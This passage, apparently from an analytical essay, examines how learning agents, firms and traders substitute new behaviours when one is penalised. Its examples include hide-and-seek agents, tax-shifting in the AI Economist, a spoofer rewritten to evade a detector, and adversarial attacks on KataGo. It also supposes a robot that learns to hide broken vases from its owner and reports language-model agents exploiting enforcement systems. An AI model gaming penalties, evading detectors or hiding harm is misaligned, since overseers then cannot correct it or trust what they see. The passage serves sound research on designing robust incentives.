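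Early on, the partner is still choosing more or less at random, so format A pays (10 + 0 + k)/3 on average and paper pays 2/3. Format A looks better if k is above −8. If k is −100, format A pays −30 on average, so both agents turn to paper. Once they have, a hospital that tries format A alone gets 0 instead of 2, which makes paper look like the right choice.

Claus and Boutilier found that agents reached one of the equilibria worth 10 less often as the penalty grew, and considered the paper equilibrium virtually certain at a penalty of 100. Their graph averages 100 trials with agents that also tracked their partner's actions, but they report the same pattern for independent learners. In the robot example, any penalty above 1 had the same effect. The size of the penalty matters a great deal in this game because agents that are still learning incur it by accident while attempting the behaviour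 the designer wants.

Garrido-Merchán gives a similar game with three equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4, and a payoff of −20 when one agent aims for the first and the other for the second. Against a partner who chooses at random, only the action that leads to the worst equilibrium has a positive average payoff, so independent learners end up with 4. Several known remedies make agents discount bad outcomes that a partner's experimentation may have caused. Claus and Boutilier tried one such approach, in which agents favoured actions with high potential payoffs but also considered what their partner was likely to do. With a penalty of 10, it reached an optimal equilibrium every time in their preliminary tests. However, it requires agents to see each other's actions. If they can't, a designer might instead keep the penalty for mismatches low until the agents have settled on a common choice.

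### Late and fluctuating punishment

So far the penalties have been immediate and constant. Real regulators take time to notice a problem and respond, and they often respond more strongly when violations are common. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, adds both features to the replicator equation. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with the sellers' strategies, it becomes:

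ẋ(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − F·q(x(t − Δ))]

Here x is the share of agents who break a rule, a is what each gains by breaking it, and F is the size of the punishment. The probability of punishment, q, rises with the value x had a time Δ earlier. The system is in balance when the expected punishment, F·q, equals the gain, a.

Without a delay, the balance is stable, since any rise in violations brings enough extra punishment to reverse it. With a long enough delay, punishment is still light after violations become common and still heavy after most agents have stopped, so violations rise and fall in a repeating cycle. In Itkin's numerical example, the gain is 2, the punishment is 7, and 63% of agents break the rule at the balance. Cycles begin when the delay exceeds 0.47 units of time. If the probability of punishment rose half as steeply with the number of violations, the formula would allow a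 delay of 0.88 before cycles began.

Itkin also simulated a network of 240 agents, running each setting 50 times. The agents chose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour. Some agents picked actions at random from a fixed distribution, some reacted only to the current alarm level, and some used Q-learning. The table gives the share of runs in which more than 40% of agents were radical at some point in the second half.

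| Delay (steps) | Fixed behaviour | Reacting to the current alarm | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Agents who reacted at once to a low alarm were the most unstable. Itkin concludes that Q-learning dampened the swings because the agents' estimates still partly reflected past punishment. The percentages depend on the threshold. Raising it from 40% to 50% lowers the figure for reactive agents at a delay of 20 from 96% to 64%, though the order of the three types stays the same. The model also has a single alarm signal and a fixed list of actions, so its agents can't escape punishment by inventing a substitute behaviour.

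Punishment can produce cycles even when it takes effect immediately, if it depends on something that changes slowly. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) models a large population that shares a resource such as a fishery. Agents meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation restores the resource and defection depletes it. The fine for defecting is fixed, but the share of it that applies grows either as the resource becomes abundant or as it becomes scarce.

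If the fine applies when the resource is abundant and exceeds the gain from defecting against a cooperator, there are two stable outcomes. Either everyone cooperates and the resource is plentiful, or everyone defects and it runs out. In the paper's simulations, the population reached the cooperative outcome only if cooperation and the resource both started high. If the fine applies when the resource is scarce, the result depends on the fine's exact size. In one example, a fine of 2 leads to ever larger swings in cooperation and the resource, while a fine of 2.5 leads to regular cycles. The paper's formulas imply that with a fine of 3, the system would settle with 83% of agents cooperating and the resource a little over half full.

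*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) also found cycles in a model of a shared resource, although its agents played repeatedly and an institution rewarded cooperation as well as fining defection. These results all come from mathematical models, which differ on how a fine's size and timing affect stability. In all of them, a fall in violations soon after a penalty may be only one phase of a cycle.

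The amount of punishment can change too, if the agents themselves have to provide it. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) includes agents who cooperate and give up some of their payoff to punish defectors. Before any outside institution intervenes, a punisher's payoff is an ordinary cooperator's payoff minus an amount proportional to the share of defectors. So as long as there are any defectors, punishers become rarer relative to ordinary cooperators. The penalty for defecting shrinks as punishers' share of the population falls.

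## Which penalties stop the substitution and which do not

A penalty has four parts: its trigger, the chance of detection, the size of the fine, and the slope, meaning how steeply the fine rises with the harm. Strengthening one part doesn't always make up for a weakness in another. In the factory example, no fine for dumping solvent A could have stopped the factory from dumping solvent B, because solvent B never triggered it.

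### When a fine outweighs the gain

An agent that cares only about its average payoff gives up a behaviour if the gain, g, is less than the chance of detection, p, times the fine, F:

g < pF

Under the deterrence condition, the expected fine must exceed what the factory saves by dumping. Dumping solvent A saved the factory 10, and a fine of 15 outweighed that because detection was certain. If inspectors catch only half of the dumping, the expected fine is 7.5, and the fine must rise above 20 to deter it.

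That calculation compares dumping A with treating the waste, but the factory can also dump B, which saves 9. It therefore switches from A to B as soon as the expected fine exceeds 1. A fine can be large enough to make the factory change solvents but much too small to make it treat its waste. To end the dumping, the regulator has to meet the condition for every harmful option, and the options can differ in gain and chance of detection.

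Suppose the regulator instead fines the factory whenever inspectors find any solvent in the water at the town bridge. The factory can dump by day, dump at night, or build a pipe that empties downstream of the bridge.

| | Saving before fines | Chance of detection | Payoff with a fine of 15 | Payoff with a fine of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dump by day** | 10 | 80% | −2 | −70 |
| **Dump at night** | 9 | 10% | 7.5 | −1 |
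| **Build the pipe** | 7 | 0% | 7 | 7 |
| **Treat the waste** | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With a fine of 15, the factory dumps at night. Inspectors occasionally catch night dumping, so a fine of 100 stops it, but the factory then builds the pipe, which no fine can deter. Solvent at the bridge is only a symptom of pollution, and inspectors have no chance of detecting pollution that doesn't produce it.

### Effort moves to what nobody measures

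Rewards can cause the same problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who hires someone to do several tasks, or one task with several aspects. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills tested. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her geography students the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

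In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on each signal. The worker's payoff is the expected pay, minus the personal cost of the effort, minus an amount for the risk of having pay depend on those signals. Much of the analysis assumes that the personal cost depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on one task is as tiring as an hour on another.

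Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them. On a fixed salary, she can divide them as the school asks. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, an hour of test preparation pays more than an hour of anything else and is no harder for her, so she spends all 40 hours on it. A fine for low scores would have the same effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can therefore be the best contract, even when the employer has a good measure of some of the output and the worker responds strongly to pay.

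They also find that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it, and that restrictions are most useful when the task is hard to measure. An employer can let a salesperson on commission do personal business during working hours, because the commission is already a reason to get back to selling. An official on a fixed wage has no such reason, so the employer restricts outside activities instead. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones.

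### Why the slope matters

Suppose a factory saves 7 by dumping a little solvent and 10 by dumping a lot. The expected fine is 3 for a little and 9 for a lot, so the factory dumps a little, for a net gain of 4 rather than 1. To be strict about small offences, the regulator then raises the expected fine for dumping a little to 9. Dumping a little now loses the factory 2, while dumping a lot still gains it 1, so it dumps a lot.

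In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler called the extra deterrence against the worse offence marginal deterrence. He argued that if the punishment for stealing five dollars is the loss of a hand, the thief might as well steal five thousand. In the factory example, the regulator could restore marginal deterrence by raising the expected fine for dumping a lot to more than 10. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. If the regulator can impose at most 9, the fine for dumping a little has to stay below 6 to keep the factory from dumping a lot.

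Slope matters even more when the agent can vary the harm continuously, as a group of firms can when it fixes a price. Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, models a cartel that sets its price each period and risks detection. If the authorities catch it, each firm pays a fixed fine, F, plus damages, X, and collusion ends. The damages in period t are:

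Xₜ = βXₜ₋₁ + γx(Pₜ)

Here x(Pₜ) is the harm done by the current price. US courts calculate it as the overcharge (the price minus what the firms would have charged without the cartel) times the quantity sold. γ is the multiple of that harm that the firms must pay. The factor β is below 1 because old overcharges become harder to document.

In this model, the cartel raises its price gradually and then holds it steady. The steady price is lower if the damages multiple or the chance of detection is higher, but the fixed fine has no effect on it. If fines are the only penalty, the steady price is the same as it would be without any antitrust law. Sudden price changes are what make customers suspicious, so once the price is steady, the chance of detection and the expected fine are the same at a high price as at a low one, but damages grow with the overcharge.

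In a simplified example, each unit costs 2 to make and customers buy 10 − P units at a price of P. Without a cartel, the firms charge 4 and earn 12 between them. A cartel earns (P − 2)(10 − P), which peaks at 16 when the price is 6. The percentages in the table show what the cartel expects to pay as a share of damages, after allowing for the chance of detection.

| Penalty | Cartel's best price | Cartel's profit after expected penalties |
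|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 16 |
| Fixed fine, expected cost 3 per period | 6 | 13 |
| Fixed fine, expected cost 5 per period | 6 | 11, so the firms are better off without a cartel |
| Damages at 20%, overcharge measured from 4 | 5.75 | 14.5 |
| Damages at 40%, overcharge measured from 4 | 5.33 | 13.1 |
| Damages at 20%, overcharge measured from 3 | 5.88 | 13.6 |

The fixed fine doesn't change the price until it makes the cartel unprofitable, and then the price falls to 4. A heavy enough fixed fine therefore does better than any of the damages in the table. But Harrington cites an estimate that US price-fixing cartels had about a 15% chance of indictment in any 12 months, and at that rate the deterrence condition requires a fine of nearly seven times the cartel's yearly gain. Damages can also be weaker in practice. US law sets them at three times the overcharge, but firms that settle out of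 court often pay only the overcharge itself.

The last row of the table shows a result that Harrington found surprising. Measuring the overcharge from a lower, more competitive benchmark price increases the damages, yet it leads the cartel to charge more. When the cartel raises its price, it owes more on each unit it still sells but nothing on the sales it loses. A lower benchmark increases the damages it avoids on each lost sale, so total damages rise less steeply with the cartel's price.

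The result for fixed fines depends on what makes a cartel more likely to be detected. In earlier models, a higher price made detection more likely, and larger fines lowered the price. Harrington tried this assumption too, but the cartel's price then jumped at the start and declined afterwards, whereas real cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine raised their prices over many periods. Harrington also notes that fixed fines affect the cartel's path to the steady price, but not the steady price itself. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, has since tried damages of this kind on language-model sellers.

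### Penalties that cancel themselves out

A designer of learning agents can also add a penalty that does not change which behaviour is best. This comes from research on reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards in training because its real reward arrives too late to guide it well. Extra rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. In one experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

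Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns each state of the world, s, a number called its potential, Φ(s). An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula, γ is the discount factor, which determines how much less the agent values a reward that comes one step later. Over a whole run, the potential of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The potential of the last state is zero by convention, so every plan from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan does not change.

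A potential-based penalty works like a refundable deposit. Suppose a dirty river has a potential of −5, a clean one has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The factory loses 5 when it makes the river dirty and gets 5 back when the river is clean again or the run ends, so dumping is still profitable if it was profitable without the penalty.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when there are several agents. If the others keep their strategies fixed, the extra reward changes an agent's total by the same amount whatever it does, so an agent that had nothing to gain by switching still has nothing to gain. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also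 proved a converse, that for any extra reward that depends on the states but is not potential-based, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. A designer who wants to remove a bad equilibrium therefore needs some other kind of reward or penalty, though not every other kind will work.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the two agents get 10 if they then choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, agents ended up with the 10 in 72% of cases. Potentials that favoured matching raised this to 100%. When the potentials favoured mismatching, it fell to zero, but the agents settled on the safe route because mismatching was not an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when the researchers gave them ordinary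 bonuses, including 30 for reaching the mismatched state, with nothing to cancel them out.

Shaping might make the sellers in the earlier example more likely to settle on competition instead of price matching, but price matching would still be an equilibrium. Removing it requires changing the strategies' relative payoffs. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both players' payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

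### A formula for the smallest sufficient penalty

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) gives a formula for how large a penalty has to be in a multi-agent system (MAS). Software logs what the agents do and tracks a statistic for each rule, such as how unequal the agents' rewards are or how closely two agents' actions follow each other. If a statistic stays too high for too long, the software estimates each agent's share of the responsibility, ρ, and subtracts λρ from that agent's reward in each of the next H steps.

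The main theorem says that if λH is greater than g, the share of steps in which agents break a rule will in the long run be at most:

η* = αH / (λH − g)

Here g is the most that rule-breakers can gain per step and α is the rate of false alarms. Solving for λ gives g/H + α/η*. The paper gives the smallest penalty as (g + αH)/(Hη*), but this formula doesn't follow from the theorem and is always larger. For example, if g is 1, H is 25, α is 0.05 and the target η* is 10%, the theorem gives a penalty of 0.54 per step and the paper's formula gives 0.9.

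Neither figure would deter an agent that kept breaking the rule while the penalty applied, because it would gain up to 1 per step and lose less than 1. The proof outline assumes that the penalty exceeds the gain in every step, but the theorem's stated condition does not guarantee this. The shares of responsibility for an event add up to 1, so if ten agents are equally responsible, each incurs only a tenth of λ. The penalty is therefore weakest against behaviour that many agents take part in.

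The formula also leaves out the chance of detection, which depends on what the detector can measure. The detector checks only the rules that designers declared in advance. For each rule, it keeps a running total of how far the statistic exceeds its normal level plus an allowance. If inequality is normally 0.20 and the allowance is 0.05, agents who hold it at 0.24 never add to the total. Alqithami assumes that some agents know the thresholds and may try to stay just below them, as the robot did when it slowed to just under 5. The theorem limits harm only if the declared rules cover every harmful substitute and the statistics rise whenever agents use one.

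Alqithami describes the penalties as a form of potential-based shaping, but they don't fit the definition, because an agent loses λρ in reward for H steps and never gets it back. Potential-based shaping would also leave every equilibrium in place, which contradicts the paper's claim that the penalties make undesirable equilibria unprofitable. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the theory to potentials that change over time, but the extra reward must still be a difference between potentials, so the contradiction remains. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for training cooperating agents, turns scores for each agent's contribution into such potentials, but it does this to speed up learning without changing the agents' goal, whereas a penalty is meant to change that goal.

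In Alqithami's simulations, the penalties made almost no difference. In one test, 10 agents requested parts of a shared resource, and any request granted above a certain size counted as a violation. The violation rate was 52% with ordinary training and still 52% when the system could only impose penalties. It fell to 41% when the system could only override the agents' actions, and the full system did no better. Every version of the simulation already included a small penalty for each violation, so the test is weak evidence about penalties in general. Across all 324 settings, the full system typically reduced violations by about 12%.

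### When patching comes to an end

In other circumstances, penalties work well and have advantages over charges. A charge has to be set at the right rate. When it was 6 per unit instead of 8, the robot settled at a harmful speed of 3. A fine only has to be large enough, so a regulator who doesn't know the agent's gain can set it well above any plausible gain. Fines also suit harms that nobody should be able to pay to cause, such as poisoning a town's drinking water.

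A narrow penalty can do a lot of good if substitutes are scarce. Suppose 100 factories use solvent A, and solvent B would work in only 40 of them. A penalty for dumping A makes the other 60 treat their waste. Some penalties themselves change the underlying incentives. Damages like those in Harrington's model apply only after detection, but they depend on the overcharge, not on how the firms arranged it.

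A series of narrow penalties can succeed too. In the table below, a regulator takes six months to notice each harmful behaviour and penalise it, and honest conduct earns the agent 5 a month.

| Behaviour | Payoff per month | Harm per month | Harm before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| **B** | 8 | 10 | 60 |
| **C** | 6 | 15 | 90 |
| **Honest conduct** | 5 | 0 | – |
| **D** | 4 | 20 | – |

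After three penalties, the agent turns to honest conduct because its payoff is higher than D's. By then, 18 months have passed and the total harm is 210. The regulator never has to penalise D, although it is the most harmful behaviour. If the regulator had also raised the payoff from honest conduct to 7, two penalties would have been enough and the harm would have been 120. If the first penalty had covered B and C as well as A, the harm would have been 60.

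Substitution can continue indefinitely even if each substitute has a lower payoff than the last. If the payoffs were 10, 8, 7, 6.5, halving their distance from 6 each time, they would never fall below 5 and the patching would never end. If they fell by 0.1 each time, the patching would take 50 penalties and 25 years. The sequence can also start again when agents discover new options or the rules of the setting change. Designers of radio-spectrum auctions, for example, have had to revise their rules repeatedly.

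### Covering substitutes that nobody has seen yet

If the harmful options are few and fixed, a designer can penalise all of them at the start, as Khalifa and colleagues did. But the designer has to check every option, and missing even one may be enough for the agent to find a substitute.

A list of permitted actions forbids any new behaviour until someone approves it. Under such a rule, the factory could discharge only approved substances and would have to apply before using solvent C. Harmless and useful innovations would have to wait as well. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent with 100 approved actions can perform a million different sequences of three, and nobody will have checked them all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, a list like this makes most sense where performance is hard to measure, because good incentives are then hard to provide.

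An agent could also generalise from its past corrections. The cleaning robot, for example, would infer "don't break vases" from rules about particular colours. Learning systems often favour simple rules, which helps here because the general rule is simpler than a list of colours. But the same corrections also fit the rule "don't let the owner see you break a vase", and a robot that learned this would hide the pieces. The more the corrections depend on what the owner notices, the harder it is to tell the two rules apart. Khalifa and colleagues' complete penalty also reduced cheating it didn't cover, which is some evidence that generalisation can work.

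Legislators face the same difficulty with tax avoidance, and many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule. The United Kingdom's version, in force since 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The rule doesn't name specific schemes, so making a small change to a scheme doesn't exempt it.

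A broad standard like this can also remove the sharp cutoff that made the robot choose a speed just under 5. Suppose the owner penalises "reckless" speeds by 24, and the chance that the owner considers a speed reckless rises evenly from zero at a speed of 2 to 100% at 5. Between those speeds, each extra unit of speed adds 8 to the expected penalty, just as the charge did, so the robot chooses a speed of 2.

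The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what will be penalised. Suppose the owner sometimes considers even harmless speeds reckless, so that the chance of a penalty starts rising at a speed of 1. If the penalty is 40, the robot slows to 1 and leaves useful cleaning undone. Taxpayers may likewise abandon legitimate transactions that a court might misjudge. The tax authority also has to argue about what was reasonable in each disputed case, which takes much longer than checking whether someone used a listed scheme.

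## Simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning

Simulations are convenient for studying substitution because the designer sets every payoff and can record every action. In several well-known simulations from 2019 to 2024, agents adapted to a penalty, a tax or a defence. Experiments from 2026 test penalties more directly, and in many of them the agents stopped the penalised behaviour without finding a useful substitute.

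### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, hiders gain 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 otherwise, and seekers get the opposite. Seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game, and nobody scores during that time. Agents also lose 10 points if they go too far outside an 18-metre square.

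The technology site Packt Hub reports that without the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. None of the six main strategies that Baker and colleagues describe involves leaving the area, so the penalty seems to have worked, although they don't say how often hiders ran away when it was applied and when it wasn't. Hiders also exploited errors in the simulated physics to remove ramps from the area, and a penalty on agents' own positions doesn't cover this. A simpler version of the game also penalised taking objects outside, and didn't let agents lock ramps. In that version, hiders kept the ramp from the seekers by dragging it into their own room.

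The best-known substitution in the game was a response to the other team. After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the area. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but about 270 million games later seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because agents can push themselves along even when standing on the object they're holding.

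Surfing is a close substitute, since the seekers still use a ramp to get over a wall and have only added a box to carry them there. It took so long to appear that someone who stopped the experiment after 300 million games would have concluded that locking the ramps had worked. Agents trained with much less data per update never even reached the ramp-locking stage. A study may therefore find no substitute because it trained its agents too little.

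Hiders responded to surfing by locking every box before building their shelter, which blocked all box-based attacks. However, teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues doubt that the game has any further strategies to discover.

A variant of the game comes closer to a controlled test of a penalty. Three hiders had to protect food in the middle of a room from two seekers, and lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, and penalised them for going near the outer wall. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers then changed when the penalty applied.

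| When hiders lost points near the wall | What they learned to do | Training needed (billions of samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Push the seekers into a corner and trap them, with one hider staying inside the trap | 35 |
| After the preparation phase | Push the seekers into a corner, get out and trap them | 70 |
| Throughout the game | Stay near the centre and push the seekers towards the corner with a long box | 140 |

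Each extension of the penalty doubled the training time and changed the details of the strategy, but the seekers still ended up in the corner. Pushing seekers with a box is about the closest possible substitute for pushing them directly. The experiment shows agents working around a penalty that hindered them. However, that penalty was for approaching the wall, and penalising the trapping of seekers itself might have had a different effect.

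### Moving income between tax years

A tax works much like a penalty, though its usual purpose is to raise money rather than stop the taxed activity. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade and build houses. They pay income tax in each of ten tax years and receive equal shares of the revenue. High earners learned to work more in some years and less in others, and paid less tax than if they had earned the same average income evenly.

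The agents didn't do this under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, where the rate rises with income. To see why, suppose an agent earns 200 coins over two years and can choose when to earn them.

| Tax schedule | Tax on 100 coins in each year | Tax on 0 in one year and 200 in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 100, 10% above that | 100 | 60 |
| 30% on everything | 60 | 60 |
| 10% on the first 100, 50% above that | 20 | 60 |

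Shifting income saves tax only if the rate falls at higher incomes. A government that banned shifting would have to decide which low-income years were genuine, whereas a flat or rising schedule removes the reason to shift. But such a schedule may have other drawbacks. In these simulations, the US-style schedule, which rises with income, did worse than the best schedule on both measures of social welfare.

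The best schedules came from a second learning system, the planner, which set tax rates while the agents adapted to them. Zheng and colleagues first exposed the agents to highly random rates so they would know how to respond to whatever rates the planner set. In the four-agent economy, the planner's rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets just below and above. The product of equality and productivity was over 12% higher than under Emmanuel Saez's standard tax formula. With ten agents, it was 8.6% higher.

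The planner achieved this despite the agents' tax avoidance. It was instructed only to raise welfare given everything the agents did, not to stop them shifting income. The substitute behaviour is very close to the original, since the agents do the same kinds of work and change only its timing.

The simulation also shows how hard it is to predict responses from past data. Saez's formula uses an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. A typical statistical estimate from the simulated data was 0.87, but the formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arose because the agents affected one another. When the tax on the most skilled builder rose, that agent bought less wood and stone, and the price fell. The poorer agents who sold these materials then lost income, even though the higher rate didn't apply to them.

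### A market manipulator and its detector

Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, studied spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing large orders it doesn't intend to complete. Their simulated spoofer buys a security, places fake buy orders to push up the price, and then sells. It can also do the reverse. A detector learns to distinguish the spoofer's orders from those of a market maker, a legitimate trader who offers both to buy and to sell. A second program then rewrites the spoofer's orders to look like a market maker's, the detector trains on the rewritten orders, and the cycle repeats. This is adversarial learning rather than reinforcement learning, but it addresses the same problem of an agent adapting to a rule.

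| Strategy | Payoff | Effect on price, relative to original spoofing | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| First adaptation | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second adaptation | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Third adaptation | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same plan without fake orders | 324 | 0% | – | – |

Every adaptation evaded the existing detector almost completely. The fake orders originally added 87 to the trader's payoff, but only 38 after one adaptation. After two, the spoofer did no better than a trader following the same plan without fake orders. By the third, its effect on the price was close to the 15% that Wang and Wellman measured for an ordinary market maker. A regulator who counted only the spoofers it caught would miss these changes and think the detector had failed.

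The detector succeeded because orders that looked legitimate were much less useful for manipulation, which won't be true of every harmful behaviour. In the factory example, solvent B escaped the penalty and was almost as profitable as solvent A. The program that rewrote the orders minimised a combination of how suspicious they looked and how far they differed from the originals, with no direct instruction to make money. A spoofer that sought profit directly might have kept more of its gains. Because the researchers built in a preference for small changes, the study can't show whether a spoofer without that preference would choose a close substitute.

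Two years earlier, *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) tested a change to the market instead, which hid some information about outstanding orders. Wang and colleagues designed more sophisticated spoofers that probed for the hidden information, and found that the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

### Go programs with a known weakness

In the board game Go, a defence can make one winning tactic stop working without penalising it. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but an attacking program could lure it into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then capture the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against an undefended version of KataGo, although amateurs could beat the attacker.

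Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added examples of the attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence. In the table, "search" measures how much the defending program looks ahead before each move. More search makes the program stronger, and 64 is enough for superhuman play.

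| Defence | New attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | Cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| More examples, including the two attacks above (May 2024 version) | Larger cyclic variant | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic variant from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
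| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic variant from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different neural network | Cyclic variant | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks closely resembled the old one. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, and human players would find them about equally easy to defend against. The gift attack, by contrast, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing.

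The attackers seem to have found close substitutes partly because of weaknesses that remained in KataGo, and not only because most of them started from a program that already used the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues started two attackers from an earlier version that had not yet learned that attack. One discovered the gift attack, but the other, facing the program from the nine rounds, learned a cyclic attack anyway.

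The defences did help. In the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. The separate attacker that won 81% of games won only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. But so far, a new attacker has usually taken much less computing to train than the program it beats, and the one that discovered the gift attack used 6% as much as its target.

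### Teams that stop cooperating

Penalties can also fail because agents stop the penalised behaviour but then can't complete their task. In *When Cooperation Must Change*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make teams that had already learned to cooperate abandon one habit each. In the passage task, for example, one robot blocks or gives way at a narrow gap while another goes through. One method continued training with a fixed penalty for the habit. Their own method, CARVE, identifies the decisions that lead to the habit and trains the agents towards alternatives that still achieve the task.

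| Task | Runs with the habit: before | With the penalty | With CARVE | Task reward: before | With the penalty | With CARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooking** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 216 | 0 | 109 |
| **Warehouse** | 88% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.25 |
| **Foraging** | 79% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.63 |
| **Combat** | 47% | 25% | 14% | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| **Robots moving as a flock** | 36% | 19% | 16% | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
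| **Robots giving way** | 50% | 40% | 31% | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| **Robots in a passage** | 34% | 22% | 21% | 47.5 | 128.1 | 158.2 |

In the first three tasks, the penalty eliminated the habit, but the teams earned no reward. CARVE also eliminated the habit, and its teams still earned a reward, so an acceptable way of doing the task existed and the penalised teams hadn't found it. Their problem is like that of the two hospitals choosing a record format, where one agent gains nothing by changing its behaviour unless its partner changes too. CARVE reduces this problem by working out what the agents should do together.

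The penalty had its best result on the passage task, where the robots used the habit about a third less often and earned much more reward. But reward also rose under several of the other methods Wu and colleagues tried, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training. The figures don't show what the robots did instead, so we can't tell whether they adopted a close variant of the habit or a very different way through.

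Penalties have worked better when agents also had help finding acceptable behaviour. *RLVP*, whose agents became inactive when they had only a penalty to learn from, also tested a fuller method. This method kept the reward for finishing the task and added examples of compliant behaviour, credit for doing what the rules required, and a gradual adjustment during training. Of the combinations tested, only this one consistently achieved both high task success and almost no violations.

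*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement systems to get ahead of competitors, without being trained or told to. Systems that tracked each agent's reliability and increased the penalty for repeated violations were harder to exploit in three simulated environments, at a similar or lower cost.

### What replaces the penalised behaviour

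To find out how often penalties lead to substitution, researchers need to record both whether agents stop the penalised behaviour and what they do instead. *NormGym* (2026) reports some of this. Its agents had to reach goals while following a norm they had not been told. The researchers trained two types of neural network with and without penalties of 20 points for breaking the norm and 5 for a collision. The results below are for layouts the agents had seen in training.

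| Outcome | First network, no penalties | First network, penalties | Second network, no penalties | Second network, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reached the goal and followed the norm** | 6.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| **Reached the goal but broke the norm** | 93.3% | 2.7% | 89.6% | 3.3% |
| **Did not reach the goal** | 0% | 89.3% | 1.7% | 84.0% |

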